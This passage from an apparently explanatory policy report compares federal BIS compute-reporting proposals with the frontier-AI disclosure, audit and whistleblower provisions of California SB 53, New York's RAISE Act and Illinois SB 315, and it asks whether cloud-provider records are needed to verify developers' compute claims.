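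Officials in California and New York can let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. The Illinois Senate's version would let a federal standard replace the state's requirements only if it also required independent audits, so a company could not avoid the audit by following a weaker federal reporting rule.

If Congress did override the state laws, the government would lose most of the disclosures that developers must now make by law. Cloud providers' reporting would not change, because the states require nothing from them.

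### State and federal disclosure compared

The state laws are mainly meant to inform the public, whereas the federal survey of January 2024 and BIS's draft quarterly rule were designed to inform a few officials in confidence.

| | Federal survey | Draft quarterly rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Answered in 2024 | Never final | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
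| Notice before training | Companies reported planned large runs | Up to six months ahead | None | None for a run, but the company must register | None for a run, but the company must register |
| Amount of computation | Questions not public | BIS could ask for it | No figure required | No figure required | No figure required |
| Security of model weights | Ordered, but Commerce did not say whether it asked | In answers to BIS | Practices described in the framework | Practices described in the framework | Practices described in the framework |
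| Test results | Red-team results | Red-team results | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Who receives the information | BIS | BIS | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General |
| Is it public? | No | No | Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits |
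| Who can check it | BIS, by subpoena | BIS, by further questions or subpoena | Attorney General, through a lawsuit; employees can report violations | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | Auditors; Attorney General, through a lawsuit; employees can report violations |

The state laws cover some companies that the federal rule would not have. BIS's draft rule applied only to US persons, while the states' definitions of a developer have no such limit. Crowell & Moring concludes that the laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because all of them have users in at least one of the three states. A French company that trained a frontier model in France would not have had to report to BIS, but it must publish a transparency report if it offers the model in California.

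The states learn much less about training than BIS would have under its draft rule. Suppose an American developer with more than $500 million in revenue rents 120,000 chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 72 days. BIS's draft would normally have required notice before the run. California receives nothing when the company signs the contract or starts training, unless a critical safety incident occurs. If the company uses the finished model internally and assesses the risk of that use, the state should receive a summary of the assessment within about three months. The public learns of the model when the company releases it, and the transparency report need not state how many operations the training took.

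### What audits and whistleblowers can replace

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Heim and colleagues had recommended reports from cloud providers because the government had to rely on developers' own accounts, a problem the audits also address.

Among other things, an auditor can compare a published summary with the full test results, find out whether staff followed the framework before a release, and examine who had access to the weights. A cloud company cannot see these things, so a provider report would have been almost useless for checking them.

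The developer's framework determines whether an auditor also checks the amount of computation. If a developer promises to repeat its safety tests each time it uses four times as much computation, the auditor has to know how much the developer used, and the cloud provider's invoices would be good evidence. A developer that makes no such promise could argue that the invoices are irrelevant. The auditor also has no power over the cloud provider, so it sees only the invoices that the developer hands over.

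Audits cannot reveal a developer that conceals that the law covers it, because developers hire their own auditors. If a company claimed that its largest model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations when it had actually used 3 × 10²⁶, it would appear to need neither a framework nor an audit. A cloud provider's rental records would show that the claim was false, and the cluster clause in SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request them.

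An employee might expose a company that hid the size of a model to avoid SB 53's duties. Hiding it would violate the law once those duties fell due, so a covered employee who reported it to the Attorney General would have legal protection. But the state cannot count on anyone coming forward, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training runs, so an undisclosed run is not in itself a violation that an employee could report.

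The special protection covers few people at cloud companies. A technician who notices a customer running an enormous training job is not a covered employee, because the technician does not assess catastrophic risks for a frontier developer. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law might protect a technician who reports a violation. But the technician would first have to know that the customer had broken the law, which the size of a rental alone would not show.

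SB 53 gives California a reason to reconsider whether cloud providers should report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, and aim for definitions that allow this. A definition based on 10²⁶ operations is hard for outsiders to verify without records from whoever supplied the computing power. The department can recommend a different definition, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to require those records.
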